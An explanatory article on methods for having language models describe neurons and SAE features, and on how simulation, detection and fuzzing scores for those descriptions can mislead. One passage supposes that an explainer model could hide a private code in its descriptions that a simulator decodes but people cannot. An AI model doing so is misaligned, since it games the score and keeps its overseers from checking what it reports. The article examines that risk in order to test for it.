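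Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that the real prompt contained the five excerpts with the highest activations, fewer than the top 20 that Atkinson and Feucht mention. Most models that Lee and colleagues used could process only about 4,096 tokens at once, which is too few for 20 excerpts. The list format takes about four times as many tokens as plain text, so 20 excerpts of 64 tokens would need about 5,120 tokens.

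### Good and poor descriptions

OpenAI published all the descriptions and their simulation scores. To get an overview, it turned each description into a vector, clustered the vectors and had GPT-4 name each cluster. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and most of the neurons with high-scoring descriptions were not very interesting.

Lee and colleagues later wrote new descriptions for some of the same neurons, using OpenAI's prompt and several alternatives. The project page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* shows a few of them, with average human ratings out of 5:

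| Neuron | Explainer | With OpenAI's prompt | With the best-rated alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, neuron 541 | GPT-4 | "words ending in 'amy'" (4.2) | The token "amy", in any context (4.6) |
| Layer 2, neuron 1818 | GPT-4 | "words and numbers that end with 'ck'" (4.2) | "Check" in politics and in code, "ck" in other words, and some number sequences (5.0) |
| Layer 36, neuron 818 | GPT-3.5 | "words related to financial markets and economic conditions" (1.4) | Prepositions, specifically "to" (4.8) |
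| Layer 39, neuron 445 | GPT-3.5 | "text related to coding or programming, including HTML and cryptocurrency" (1.4) | Pronouns and other words that refer back to something (4.4) |

In the two poor cases, GPT-3.5 seems to have described the topic of the excerpts instead of the tokens that activated the neuron. A neuron that activates on "to" will have some excerpts about finance if the probe dataset contains enough financial news.

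Some descriptions fail completely. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4 Turbo's description of one neuron in GPT-2 Small is "not enough information provided to determine the behavior of neuron 4". The neuron is number 1950, but it was presumably the fourth in the prompt, after the three worked examples.

### Stronger explainers, human writers and revision

OpenAI found that more capable explainers wrote descriptions with higher average scores, though Atkinson and Feucht call the improvement slow. OpenAI also paid contractors to describe the same neurons and found that their descriptions were better than GPT-4's, so at least some of the low scores were due to the explainer.

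Another way to improve a description is to let the explainer revise it:

1. GPT-4 reads its first description and proposes texts that might contradict it.
2. GPT-2 processes these texts, which gives the neuron's true activations on them.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the description in light of the results.

For the invented neuron above, GPT-4 might propose testing the sentence "the bus will stop here". The activation on "stop" would be close to 0, and GPT-4 could then add to its description that the neuron responds only to negated words. OpenAI found that revision raised scores. However, revision can correct a mistake only if GPT-4 proposes a text that exposes it. If its description misses that all the excerpts contain a negation, GPT-4 has no particular reason to test a sentence without one.

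*NeuronScope* (2026) extends revision by updating descriptions repeatedly, using the neuron's activations as feedback. It criticises existing methods for writing a description in one attempt or picking the best of several. Many methods do work this way, but OpenAI's revision step and MAIA's experiments had already used such feedback.

### Simpler prompts

Lee and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's format made the excerpts hard to read, because a number interrupts the text after every token. They tried four alternatives, which mark only the tokens whose activations are at or above the 90th percentile. Five of the researchers then rated the descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced them:

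| Format | What the explainer receives | Average prompt length in tokens | Rating with GPT-3.5 | Rating with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Every token with its activation | 2,338 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Summary | Plain text, then a list of the marked tokens | 959 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | Text with brackets around the marked tokens | 886 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Highlight Summary | Brackets and a list | 1,032 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
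| Activation Value + Highlight Summary | Brackets and a list, with activations for the marked tokens | 1,360 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

With GPT-3.5, all four alternatives beat the original, and Summary did best. With GPT-4, the differences were too small to be significant. The awkward format apparently hurt GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4. The choice of neurons may have helped the original format slightly, because the raters saw only neurons whose descriptions from OpenAI had scored above 0.35.

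Simulation scores on random neurons showed a similar pattern. The average rose from 0.096 with the original format to 0.125 with Summary when GPT-3.5 was the explainer, but only from 0.121 to 0.124 when GPT-4 was. GPT-3.5 with the better prompt therefore scored about as well as GPT-4. Describing 1,000 neurons with all five formats cost about $2.50 with GPT-3.5 and $200 with GPT-4. If cost is proportional to prompt length, describing all of GPT-2 XL's neurons with GPT-4 at those prices would have cost about $22,000 with the original format and $9,000 with Summary.

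Summary did surprisingly well, given that it leaves out the activations. Adding them back for the marked tokens didn't help either explainer. Lee and colleagues concluded that explainers struggle with too much complexity. For writing a short phrase, which tokens activate the neuron seems to matter more than how strongly they activate it.

OpenAI's original prompt contains only the text that a neuron responds to, so it can't show what the neuron does in response. As OpenAI pointed out, a neuron that activates on full stops could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could help count sentences. A few later versions of the prompt add information about these effects. For example, since May 2025, Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* has also listed the output tokens that the unit promotes most.

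### Invented neurons with known answers

Ratings depend on what the raters notice in the excerpts. To test explainers against a known answer, OpenAI created 19 "neuron puzzles". Each puzzle has texts with activations the researchers made up to fit a chosen description, plus some false descriptions.

Lee and colleagues generated three descriptions per puzzle with each format. These are the results they show for GPT-4 on three of the puzzles, with the number of correct descriptions in brackets:

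| Correct description | Original format | Summary format |
|---|---|---|
| Years that are historically wrong | "numerical representations of specific years in historical events" (0 of 3) | "incorrect historical dates" (3 of 3) |
| Language about stopping or preventing something, only when negated | "verbs related to cessation or stopping" (0 of 3) | "negative sentences using the verb 'stop' in the future or present tense" (3 of 3) |
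| An unusual word that replaces a key word in an idiom | "synonyms or substitutions for words typically used in idioms or common phrases" (3 of 3) | Alternative words that replace the usual ones in idioms (3 of 3) |

The gap was smaller across all 19 puzzles than on these three. The average similarity between GPT-4's descriptions and the correct ones was 0.866 with Summary and 0.856 with the original format, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. It is also unclear why Summary did better, since GPT-4 failed all three of these puzzles with Highlight, which marks the same tokens.

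In both of the original format's failures, GPT-4 identified the right general category (years, or verbs about stopping) but missed the condition that narrows it.

### Why descriptions come out too broad

OpenAI noticed this fault in real neurons too. According to its paper's contributions list, Leo Gao discovered a "don't stop" neuron and first noticed that the descriptions were "overly broad".

Using only top examples encourages descriptions that are too broad. "Words about stopping" fits these examples as well as "negated words about stopping" does, just as "animal" fits the top images of a neuron for pets. Ranking texts by activation excludes those in which "stop" appears without a negation and the neuron stays inactive. The excerpts include many tokens with a value of 0, but most are unrelated words, such as "the" and "march" in the example above. These tokens show that the neuron doesn't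 respond to everything, but they don't rule out many overly broad descriptions.

The prompt may make this worse. Two of its three worked examples use "related to" in their descriptions, and one of these, "phrases related to community", is broader than it needs to be. The activations in that example are highest on the end of "togetherness" and on "this" in "we're all in this together". Those on "friendship" and "love" are only 0.23 and 0.09, compared with a maximum of 2.84. "Phrases about togetherness" would have fitted the evidence better. GPT-4 could easily learn from such examples that a loose category is good enough. In its 2025 version of the prompt, Neuronpedia asks the explainer to be more concise and to omit phrases like "phrases related to", but shorter wording doesn't necessarily make a description more specific.

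The instructions ask for a single sentence about one particular thing, so an explainer that finds several unrelated patterns in a polysemantic neuron's activations has to omit some or use a phrase vague enough to cover them all. *NeuronScope* attributes many vague generalisations to this requirement for a single description.

Testing a description on new text can show that it is too broad, as generated images can for vision neurons. *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method with such a test, called SASC (Summarize and Score). SASC first finds the 50 three-word phrases that activate a unit most. GPT-3 reads a random 30 of them and writes five candidate descriptions. For each candidate, it then writes ten sentences that fit the description and ten that don't, and SASC keeps the candidate with the largest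 difference in average activation between the two sets. On 54 artificial units with known topics, SASC found the right topic 88% of the time, compared with 75% without the test. When the phrases came from a randomly chosen dataset, which might have little to do with the topic, accuracy fell to 67%. SASC's descriptions of directions in BERT also scored higher than human ones in 61% of 31 cases, but this comparison favoured SASC because it had selected its descriptions by the same score. Like Describe-and-Dissect, SASC keeps a description even if all the candidates are poor, and three-word phrases may be too short to reveal some patterns. For an artificial unit that responded to ungrammatical text, SASC's description was "language".

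## Scoring a description by simulating the neuron

307,200 neurons were too many for people to check each description against the neuron's excerpts, so OpenAI scored each description by how closely a simulator's predictions followed the neuron's true activations.

### From a description to predicted activations

The simulator's prompt opens much like the explainer's and uses the same scale from 0 to 10, with a warning that most activations will be 0. It then gives some worked examples, followed by the description and the new text without the true activations.

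For each token, the simulator gives a probability to every level from 0 to 10. The prediction is the expected value:

predicted activation = 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + … + 10 × p₁₀

Suppose the description is "words about stopping" and the token is "halt". If the simulator assigns probabilities of 10% to activation level 0, 15% to 7, 30% to 8, 25% to 9 and 20% to 10, the predicted activation is the expected value, 7.7. This is close to the most probable level, 8. The difference is larger when the prediction is less certain. If level 0 has a probability of 70% and level 10 has 30%, the most probable level is 0, but the expected value is 3, which reflects the chance that the neuron activates.

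The simplest procedure uses a separate prompt for each token, so a text of 64 tokens needs 64 prompts. The "all at once" prompt gets all 64 predictions in one pass:

1. It lists the tokens of the text, one per line, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation.
2. In the worked examples, the activations are also "unknown" at first, but change to numbers partway through the text. The simulator therefore has reason to expect that a number could follow any token.
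3. The simulator processes the prompt without writing anything. At each "unknown", the researchers look up the 15 continuations that the simulator considered most probable. They keep only the numbers from 0 to 10 and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.

For example, if "unknown" has a probability of 60% and the numbers share the other 40%, a number with 12% ends up with 30%. Because all earlier activations are "unknown" too, a bad prediction for one token cannot affect the next. Like GPT-2, the simulator can use only the text up to the current token.

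This trick requires access to the simulator's probabilities, which companies do not always provide. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had GPT-4 write the descriptions but used GPT-3.5 as the simulator, because OpenAI's public interface returned probabilities only for GPT-3.5. In another version, which doesn't need probabilities, the simulator copies out the text and writes a whole number after each token. If it makes a copying mistake, every prediction for that text becomes 0, which can lower the score of a good description.

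### The correlation score

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the simulated activations s:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) ÷ √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here i runs over all tokens of all the texts, and ā and s̄ are the means. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, 0 means there is no linear relationship, and a negative score means the predictions tend to be higher where the activations are lower.

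Take a text of six tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The means are 3 and 2.67. The numerator is 42, and the two sums under the root are 110 and 87.3, so the score is 42 ÷ √(110 × 87.3), or about 0.43. The simulator predicted one of the two activations, missed the other and gave one false positive. Without the false positive, the score would be 0.73. With the false positive but a correct prediction of 8 for the last token, it would be 0.79.

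Chen shows that the score stays the same if all the predictions are multiplied by the same positive number or if the same number is added to all of them. For example, dividing them by 10 divides both the top and the bottom of the fraction by 10, and adding 1 to them also adds 1 to their mean, so their differences from the mean don't change. This is convenient because the simulator works on a scale from 0 to 10 and has no information about the neuron's real units.

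It also means that the score ignores errors in the size of the predicted activations. In the example, the squared errors of the simulation add up to 114. Predicting 3 for every token would give 110, so the simulation is slightly worse by this measure. The score of 0.43 means only that the predictions would be somewhat useful after rescaling.

Stretching the predictions unevenly does change the score. Squaring them gives 0, 0, 81, 0, 49 and 0, which keeps their order but raises the score to 0.51. A simulator that overestimates moderate activations can therefore lower the score of a good description.

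The score is undefined if the neuron never activates in the sample or the simulator predicts the same value for every token, because the denominator is then 0. Cunningham and colleagues used only random texts on which the activation varied, and skipped any feature with fewer than 20 such texts among 50,000, so their averages leave out the rarest features.

### Pooling tokens from different texts

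Pooling all the tokens can give a different score from scoring each text separately and averaging. Suppose the true activations are 0, 0, 8 and 0 in one text, and 0 throughout another text of the same length. A simulator that predicts 1 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second doesn't identify which token activates the neuron. It still gets a pooled score of 0.38, because its predictions are higher in the text where the neuron activates.

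Chen separates the two kinds of success with a formula:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The first term is the part of the score that comes from variation within texts, and the second is the part that comes from differences between texts. r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each text's mean from both, and r_b is the correlation between the texts' mean true and mean predicted activations. η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. In the example, the predictions never vary within a text, so η̂ is 1 and the first term is 0. The whole score therefore comes from the second term, with η = 0.38 and r_b = 1.

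So a description that captures only the topic of the activating texts can earn part of the score, as can some rules that do not use the description.

The scores themselves are usually low. Chen recomputed GPT-4's published scores for 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL from the stored predictions, and they averaged 0.160. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five SAE features from an early layer of a small language model, in an arbitrary order:

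| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", with weaker activations for personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The description about legal terms sounds perfectly sensible, and nothing in its wording hints at a score as low as 0.19.

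### Random texts and top-activating texts

The score depends heavily on which texts the simulator receives. Random-only scoring draws texts at random from the probe dataset and, with enough of them, estimates how well the description predicts the neuron's activations on ordinary text, which is what most users of a description would want to know. Top-and-random scoring mixes random texts with top-activating ones, usually in equal numbers.

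Cunningham and colleagues took the 20 texts that most activated a feature, out of 50,000 texts of 64 tokens each. GPT-4 wrote the description from five of them. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature's activations on another five and on five random texts, 640 tokens in total.

They would have preferred to use random texts if the sample were large enough, but most features activate strongly so rarely that 640 random tokens would probably include no strong activation. Atkinson and Feucht give the same reason for OpenAI's use of top-and-random scores, and add that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple description. Top-and-random scoring lets researchers test the method as if the problem of polysemanticity had already been solved.

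A simplified example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a neuron activates at 10 on one token in 5,000, and on all other tokens its activation fluctuates around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose also that the description predicts every strong activation perfectly but none of the fluctuations.

| Texts used for scoring | Strong activations in the sample | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All text | One per 5,000 tokens | 0.43 |
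| 640 random tokens (88% of samples) | None | About 0, or undefined |
| 640 random tokens (11% of samples) | One | 0.80 |
| Five top and five random texts | Five | 0.95 |

Even on all text, the score is only 0.43, because strong activations are so rare that small fluctuations account for most of the variance. Random samples of 640 tokens usually score far lower, but occasionally much higher. Their average is about 0.1 if undefined scores count as 0, so scores from small random samples are both noisy and too low on average. Cunningham and colleagues expected this bias for features whose activations are mostly near 0 but occasionally very large, and they add that it puts SAE features at a disadvantage compared with units that activate more often.

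In their experiments, as in OpenAI's, scores were much lower on random texts alone than on a mix of top-activating and random texts. The SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives on random texts, especially in early layers, so their advantage did not depend on including top-activating texts.

The 0.95 in the example is misleading in the other direction. It correctly reflects that the description accounts for the strong activations, but these activations are about 39 times as common in the sample as in ordinary text. A top-and-random score does not estimate the correlation on any natural text and is not comparable with a random-only score.

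### Why broad descriptions score well

Top-and-random scoring is also poor at detecting descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI's example is a description that names "stop" but leaves out the negation, the same mistake GPT-4 made in OpenAI's puzzle.

Suppose "stop" occurs once in 10,000 tokens, and a negation comes before it one time in ten. The neuron has the same activation on every negated "stop" and 0 everywhere else, and the simulator predicts an activation for every "stop". Each of the five top texts contains one negated "stop", which the simulator gets right. The five random texts have only 320 tokens between them, so there is a 97% chance that they don't contain "stop". The score is 1 in that case, and only falls to 0.91 if one of them contains a "stop" without a negation.

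On all text, nine out of ten predicted activations would be wrong, and the score would be 0.32. A random sample would need 10,000 tokens, or about 156 texts, to include one "stop" on average.

The score mainly measures recall, the share of a neuron's activations that the description covers. The five top-activating texts test this. The score is a much weaker measure of precision, the share of predicted activations that occur, because the random texts meant to test it rarely contain anything the description applies to.

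Oikarinen and colleagues measured this weakness on units in vision and language models. In one check, they removed half of the labels for a unit's best concept, which imitates a description that is too specific. In another, they added labels to random inputs until there were twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. They counted how often a score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

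A separate test used units with known concepts, such as output neurons, to measure how reliably each score ranked correct pairs of unit and concept above incorrect ones. On this measure, a perfect result is 1 and random guessing gives about 0.

| Score | Falls when half the labels are missing | Falls when labels are doubled | Ranking of correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
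| Pearson correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.09 |

Plain Pearson correlation ranked best of all the scores in the study, so the problem with the top-and-random version is its sample, not the formula. That version used only 50 inputs, 25 from the top 0.2% and 25 chosen at random, so some of its disadvantage probably comes from the small sample rather than from the use of top-activating inputs. But the small sample is the reason for using top-and-random scoring.

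As the table also shows, rank correlation is a poor substitute because it gives as much weight to the order of the many inputs that barely activate the unit as to the order of the few that activate it strongly.

Choosing the test inputs more carefully could help. *Beyond Top Activations* uses a model and importance sampling to select the most informative inputs for human raters. In its standard form, importance sampling selects important inputs more often than random sampling would, then gives them less weight so that the result still applies to the whole dataset. Top-and-random scoring also oversamples strong activations but doesn't correct for it. Weighting alone would not fix the "stop" example, though, because the sample would still lack texts with an ordinary "stop". A better test would search for texts on which the simulator predicts a high activation, whether or not the neuron activates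 there.

### Agreement with people

A score is only useful if it favours descriptions that people also consider better. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI checked this with human raters, who preferred descriptions with higher scores. Lee and colleagues' comparison of prompt formats is consistent with this, since the format that people rated highest with GPT-3.5 also raised the simulation score.

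This supports using the score for large differences and averages, but it does not show that a high-scoring description is correct. Raters who see mostly top-activating texts will fail to notice that a description is too broad, for the same reason that the score fails to penalize it. A preference between two descriptions of one neuron also can't show whether a score of 0.5 means the same thing for different neurons.

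The human check also addressed a worry that Atkinson and Feucht call "steganography", the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text. When the explainer and the simulator are the same model, a description might score well because the simulator associates its wording with the right tokens, even though that wording means little to a person.

Another test is to use a simulator unrelated to GPT-4, which should not be able to decode a private code. Chen gave GPT-4's descriptions of the 400 neurons to Jev, a commercial model that chooses between given options instead of writing text. Jev's average score was 0.197, slightly higher than GPT-4's own. When Chen shuffled the descriptions so that each neuron had another neuron's, the average fell to 0.017. Other models can evidently use most of the information in the descriptions. However, Jev's training data are secret and could include OpenAI's published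 dataset, which would weaken the test.

GPT-4 was also unlikely to develop a code, since OpenAI had not trained it to write high-scoring descriptions. The risk is greater for explainers trained on the simulation score, and for methods that generate many descriptions and keep the highest-scoring one. Both favor any wording that helps the simulator, including wording people cannot interpret.

### How the simulator affects the score

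A simulation score depends on both the description and the simulator, so a correct description will score low if the simulator applies it badly. OpenAI found that larger simulators did better, but according to Atkinson and Feucht, even the best had not reached human performance.

Chen's comparison shows how far the scores can move when the neurons, texts and descriptions all stay the same:

| Simulator | Average score on 400 neurons |
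|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.125 |
| GPT-4 | 0.160 |
| Jev | 0.197 |

Replacing the lowest-scoring simulator with the highest-scoring one raised the average score by more than half. The difference between Llama and GPT-4 could be due to chance, as GPT-4 scored higher on only 218 of the 400 neurons. Jev's 0.037-point lead over GPT-4 is unlikely to be due to chance, but about 0.027 of it came from differences between texts. Jev was mainly better at predicting which texts would activate the neuron, and only slightly better at predicting which tokens within them would. By rank correlation, Jev was no better than GPT-4 (0.074 against 0.083).

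Scores from studies with different simulators are therefore not comparable. For example, Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the simulator and OpenAI used GPT-4, so comparing their scores would not show whether SAE features are easier to describe than neurons. Both have to be scored with the same simulator, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they compared SAE features with the alternatives. Some researchers have since trained simulators specially for the task.

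A capable simulator can also make a description look better than it is. If the description is "phrases related to community", a simulator may give its highest values to "togetherness", which the description does not single out, because it is the most typical case. The score then partly reflects the simulator's good guesses, which another reader of the description might not make.

### What a score of 0.8 means

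OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, with descriptions that scored at least 0.8. It interpreted this to mean that "according to GPT-4 they account for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". This result depends on how GPT-4 applies the descriptions and covers only the texts on which each neuron is most active.

A correlation of 0.8 means that the predictions, after the best linear rescaling, explain 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the neuron's activations on the sampled texts. The typical remaining error is √(1 − 0.64), or 0.6, times the standard deviation of those activations, so it is 40% smaller than the error from always predicting their mean. A score of 0.8 does not mean that the description is right for 80% of tokens or has an 80% chance of being correct.

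Quite different descriptions can produce such a score. Suppose the ten texts contain five equally strong activations among 640 tokens, and the neuron is otherwise inactive:

| Activations found | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 of 5 | 3 | 0.79 |
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 0.77 |

A description that misses two of the five activations scores about the same as one that covers all five but also applies to three tokens where the neuron is inactive. The broader description is better for finding everything that activates the neuron, while the narrower one is better when each prediction needs to be reliable.

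The table also shows that the score depends heavily on a few of the 640 tokens. One extra hit or miss among the five strong activations can change it by more than 0.1. Some of the descriptions above 0.8 probably scored that high partly by chance and would score lower on new texts, especially since picking the highest of 307,200 noisy scores favours those raised by chance.

OpenAI warned that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on texts unlike those in the probe dataset, because they describe a correlation rather than the mechanism behind it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the best-scoring 0.6% of GPT-4's descriptions and found that, even on ordinary text, they were far from accurate in predicting when the neurons activate. A high score also doesn't show that the neuron affects the model's output in the way the description suggests.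 Researchers can test that only by changing the neuron's activations.

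## Yes-or-no tests and scores reached without reading the description

A simulator has to predict an activation for every token, so large samples take a lot of compute, and small samples rarely contain the texts that would show a description to be too broad. In July 2024, EleutherAI proposed tests that need less compute, in which a language model answers yes-or-no questions about a text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), from the same organisation, developed them further in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Neuronpedia and several later studies adopted these tests, but simulation remained common. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, list eleven studies that used simulation, four of them from 2025.

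### Detection, fuzzing and generated text

The new tests treat a description as a classifier for separating texts that activate a unit from texts that do not. Paulo and colleagues built the tests for SAE features, which suit this approach. A feature is 0 on almost every token, so a yes-or-no prediction can capture most of its variance.

In **detection**, a judge model receives the description and five texts, and answers 1 or 0 for each text. In one example from the prompt, the description is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". A text about the tight end Rob Gronkowski gets a 1, and a text about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* gets a 0. The example is a little confusing, because a text about a defensive end gets a 0 while one about a tackle and a guard gets a 1.

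In **fuzzing**, some tokens in each text are between markers, and the judge decides whether every marked token fits the description. The Gronkowski text gets a 1 when "tight end" is marked. A text about football coaches gets a 0 because the marked words are "about" and "men". Detection tests whether the description picks out the right texts, while fuzzing tests whether it picks out the right tokens.

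In the **generated-text** test, a model writes ten texts that fit the description, and the score is the number that activate the feature. Here too, if a description omits that "stop" must follow a negation, "the bus will stop here" would expose the omission, but the generator might happen to write only "don't stop". As with generated images, the test cannot show what else activates the feature. EleutherAI found that many descriptions failed to produce activating texts, but could not tell whether the descriptions or the generator caused the failures.

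Detection and fuzzing usually report balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of correct "yes" items accepted + share of correct "no" items rejected) ÷ 2

Suppose a judge accepts 40 of 50 activating texts and rejects 18 of 20 inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is (0.8 + 0.9) ÷ 2, or 0.85. A judge that always answered "yes" would be right for 71% of the texts but would score only 0.5, the same as guessing.

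Both tests are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring each feature on 100 texts:

| Test | Input tokens per feature | 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B | 100,000 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

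At the Llama prices, scoring all of GPT-2 XL's neurons would cost about $1,800 by detection, and $11,000 or $57,000 by simulation. A cheap judge also seems good enough for the yes-or-no tests, since Llama and Claude gave the same median fuzzing score (0.76). The median simulation score was 0.29 with Llama and 0.33 with Claude.

### Agreement with simulation and with people

Across 800 descriptions of SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, and detection scores had one of 0.44. Fuzzing is closer to simulation because both depend on finding the right tokens. People's ratings of 81 descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. By this measure, fuzzing and detection do about as well as simulation or better, and they take less compute.

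A single description can still score very differently on different tests. "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The description fits the marked verbs, but so many texts contain such a verb that it hardly helps to identify the texts that activate the feature. Another description, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Recognising a marked web address is easy, but a simulator also has to predict which parts of the address activate the feature.

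Fuzzing scores for individual features are fragile too. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, the intraclass correlation of the fuzzing scores was only 0.24 in one model and 0.27 in the other, compared with at least 0.82 for detection and simulation. EleutherAI's first version of fuzzing put some of the wrong marks in activating texts, and EleutherAI noticed that the judge was very poor at recognising these as wrong.

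Researchers can also use both tests on neurons, once they decide what counts as active. Paulo and colleagues counted only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token as active. With the limit of 32, the median detection score was 0.59 for neurons in Gemma 2 9B and 0.53 for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The best SAE features in the same models scored 0.74 and 0.83, and descriptions assigned at random scored 0.51.

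### Random texts and misleading metrics

Detection was meant to check precision better than simulation does, but it has the same weakness if the inactive texts are random. In the earlier example, "stop" occurs once in 10,000 tokens, nine times out of ten without a negation. A sample of 100 inactive texts of 32 tokens each then has a 75% chance of containing no "stop", in which case the description "the word 'stop'" would get a perfect score. A single "stop" in the sample would lower the balanced accuracy only to 0.995, whereas a "stop" in each of the 100 texts would lower it to 0.5.

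Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest taking inactive texts from features that point in similar directions. EleutherAI had tried this, but its method did not fully account for texts on which two similar features are both active.

The choice of metric matters as well. Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 metrics through the two checks described earlier, which remove or add concept labels. A metric passed if its score fell in more than 90% of cases in both checks, on real units and on idealised ones. The table shows some of the results for real units:

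| Metric | Falls when half the labels are missing | Falls when labels are doubled | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| AUC, description predicts activation | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| AUC, activation predicts concept | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
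| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |

Pearson correlation and cosine similarity also passed, although cosine similarity changes if a constant is added to every activation. Detection and fuzzing use balanced accuracy or the first kind of AUC, both of which are poor at identifying descriptions that are too broad. INVERT and CoSy use the second kind, which is poor at identifying descriptions that are too narrow, such as one that covers only one of a polysemantic neuron's concepts.

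Most of the failures occur because the concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron is active on a share p of inputs, and a description fits those inputs exactly. Doubling the labels adds false alarms on p ÷ (1 − p) of the inactive inputs, so

balanced accuracy = 1 − p ÷ [2(1 − p)]

If p is 10%, the score falls from 1 to 0.94, but if p is 0.1%, it falls only to 0.9995. F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), falls to 0.67 in both cases because half of the positive predictions are now wrong.

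However, switching to F1 doesn't help if the sample has equal numbers of active and random inactive inputs. With 100 of each and p at 0.1%, the doubled labels cause only 0.1 false alarms on average, and F1 stays close to 1. The sample has to reflect how rare the activations are, or the calculation has to correct for their rarity.

A good metric should pass these checks, but passing them doesn't prove that a metric is good. The checks do seem relevant to realistic mistakes, since the results barely changed when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories.

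### Simulation scores from the order of the texts

In October 2026, Chen showed that simple rules can score well without any description.

OpenAI's files for top-and-random scoring list the five top-activating texts first. Chen applied a rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 for every other token. These are the average scores on the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons introduced earlier:

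| Prediction | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's simulation from the description | 0.160 |
| Rule based only on the order of the texts | 0.227 |
| True mean activation of each text, repeated for all its tokens | 0.288 |

The rule beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. A prediction that is the same for every token in a text earns nothing from the within-text part of the score, so the formula given earlier reduces to

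r = r_b η

The correlation r_b between the texts' means cannot exceed 1, so no such prediction can score above η, which reflects the variance between texts. Predicting each text's true mean gives a score of exactly η.

For example, a neuron might have the same activation on six tokens in each of the first five of ten 64-token texts and be inactive everywhere else. The order rule then scores 0.22 without identifying any activating token. If only one token in each of those five texts activates the neuron, the rule scores 0.09. The shortcut therefore works best for neurons that activate on many tokens of their top texts.

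This result means that a pooled score of 0.160 is not enough to show that GPT-4 predicted the right tokens. It does not mean that GPT-4's simulations used the shortcut, since GPT-4 did not have access to the order of the texts. The correlation within texts is better evidence, because the order rule does not distinguish between tokens in the same text. This correlation averaged 0.143 for GPT-4 and 0.165 for Jev, the commercial model that also simulated these neurons.

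### Fuzzing scores from the marks

Chen found a larger problem in fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia. The main sample had 1,001 runs for 500 SAE features of GPT-2 small, nearly all judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. Neuronpedia centres its excerpts on the strongest activation, which therefore falls on the middle token in 91.3% of the activating texts. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

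Neuronpedia stores the models' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code. In activating texts, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text. In inactive texts, it marks a fixed number of tokens at random positions. However, it restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks always fall in the same places.

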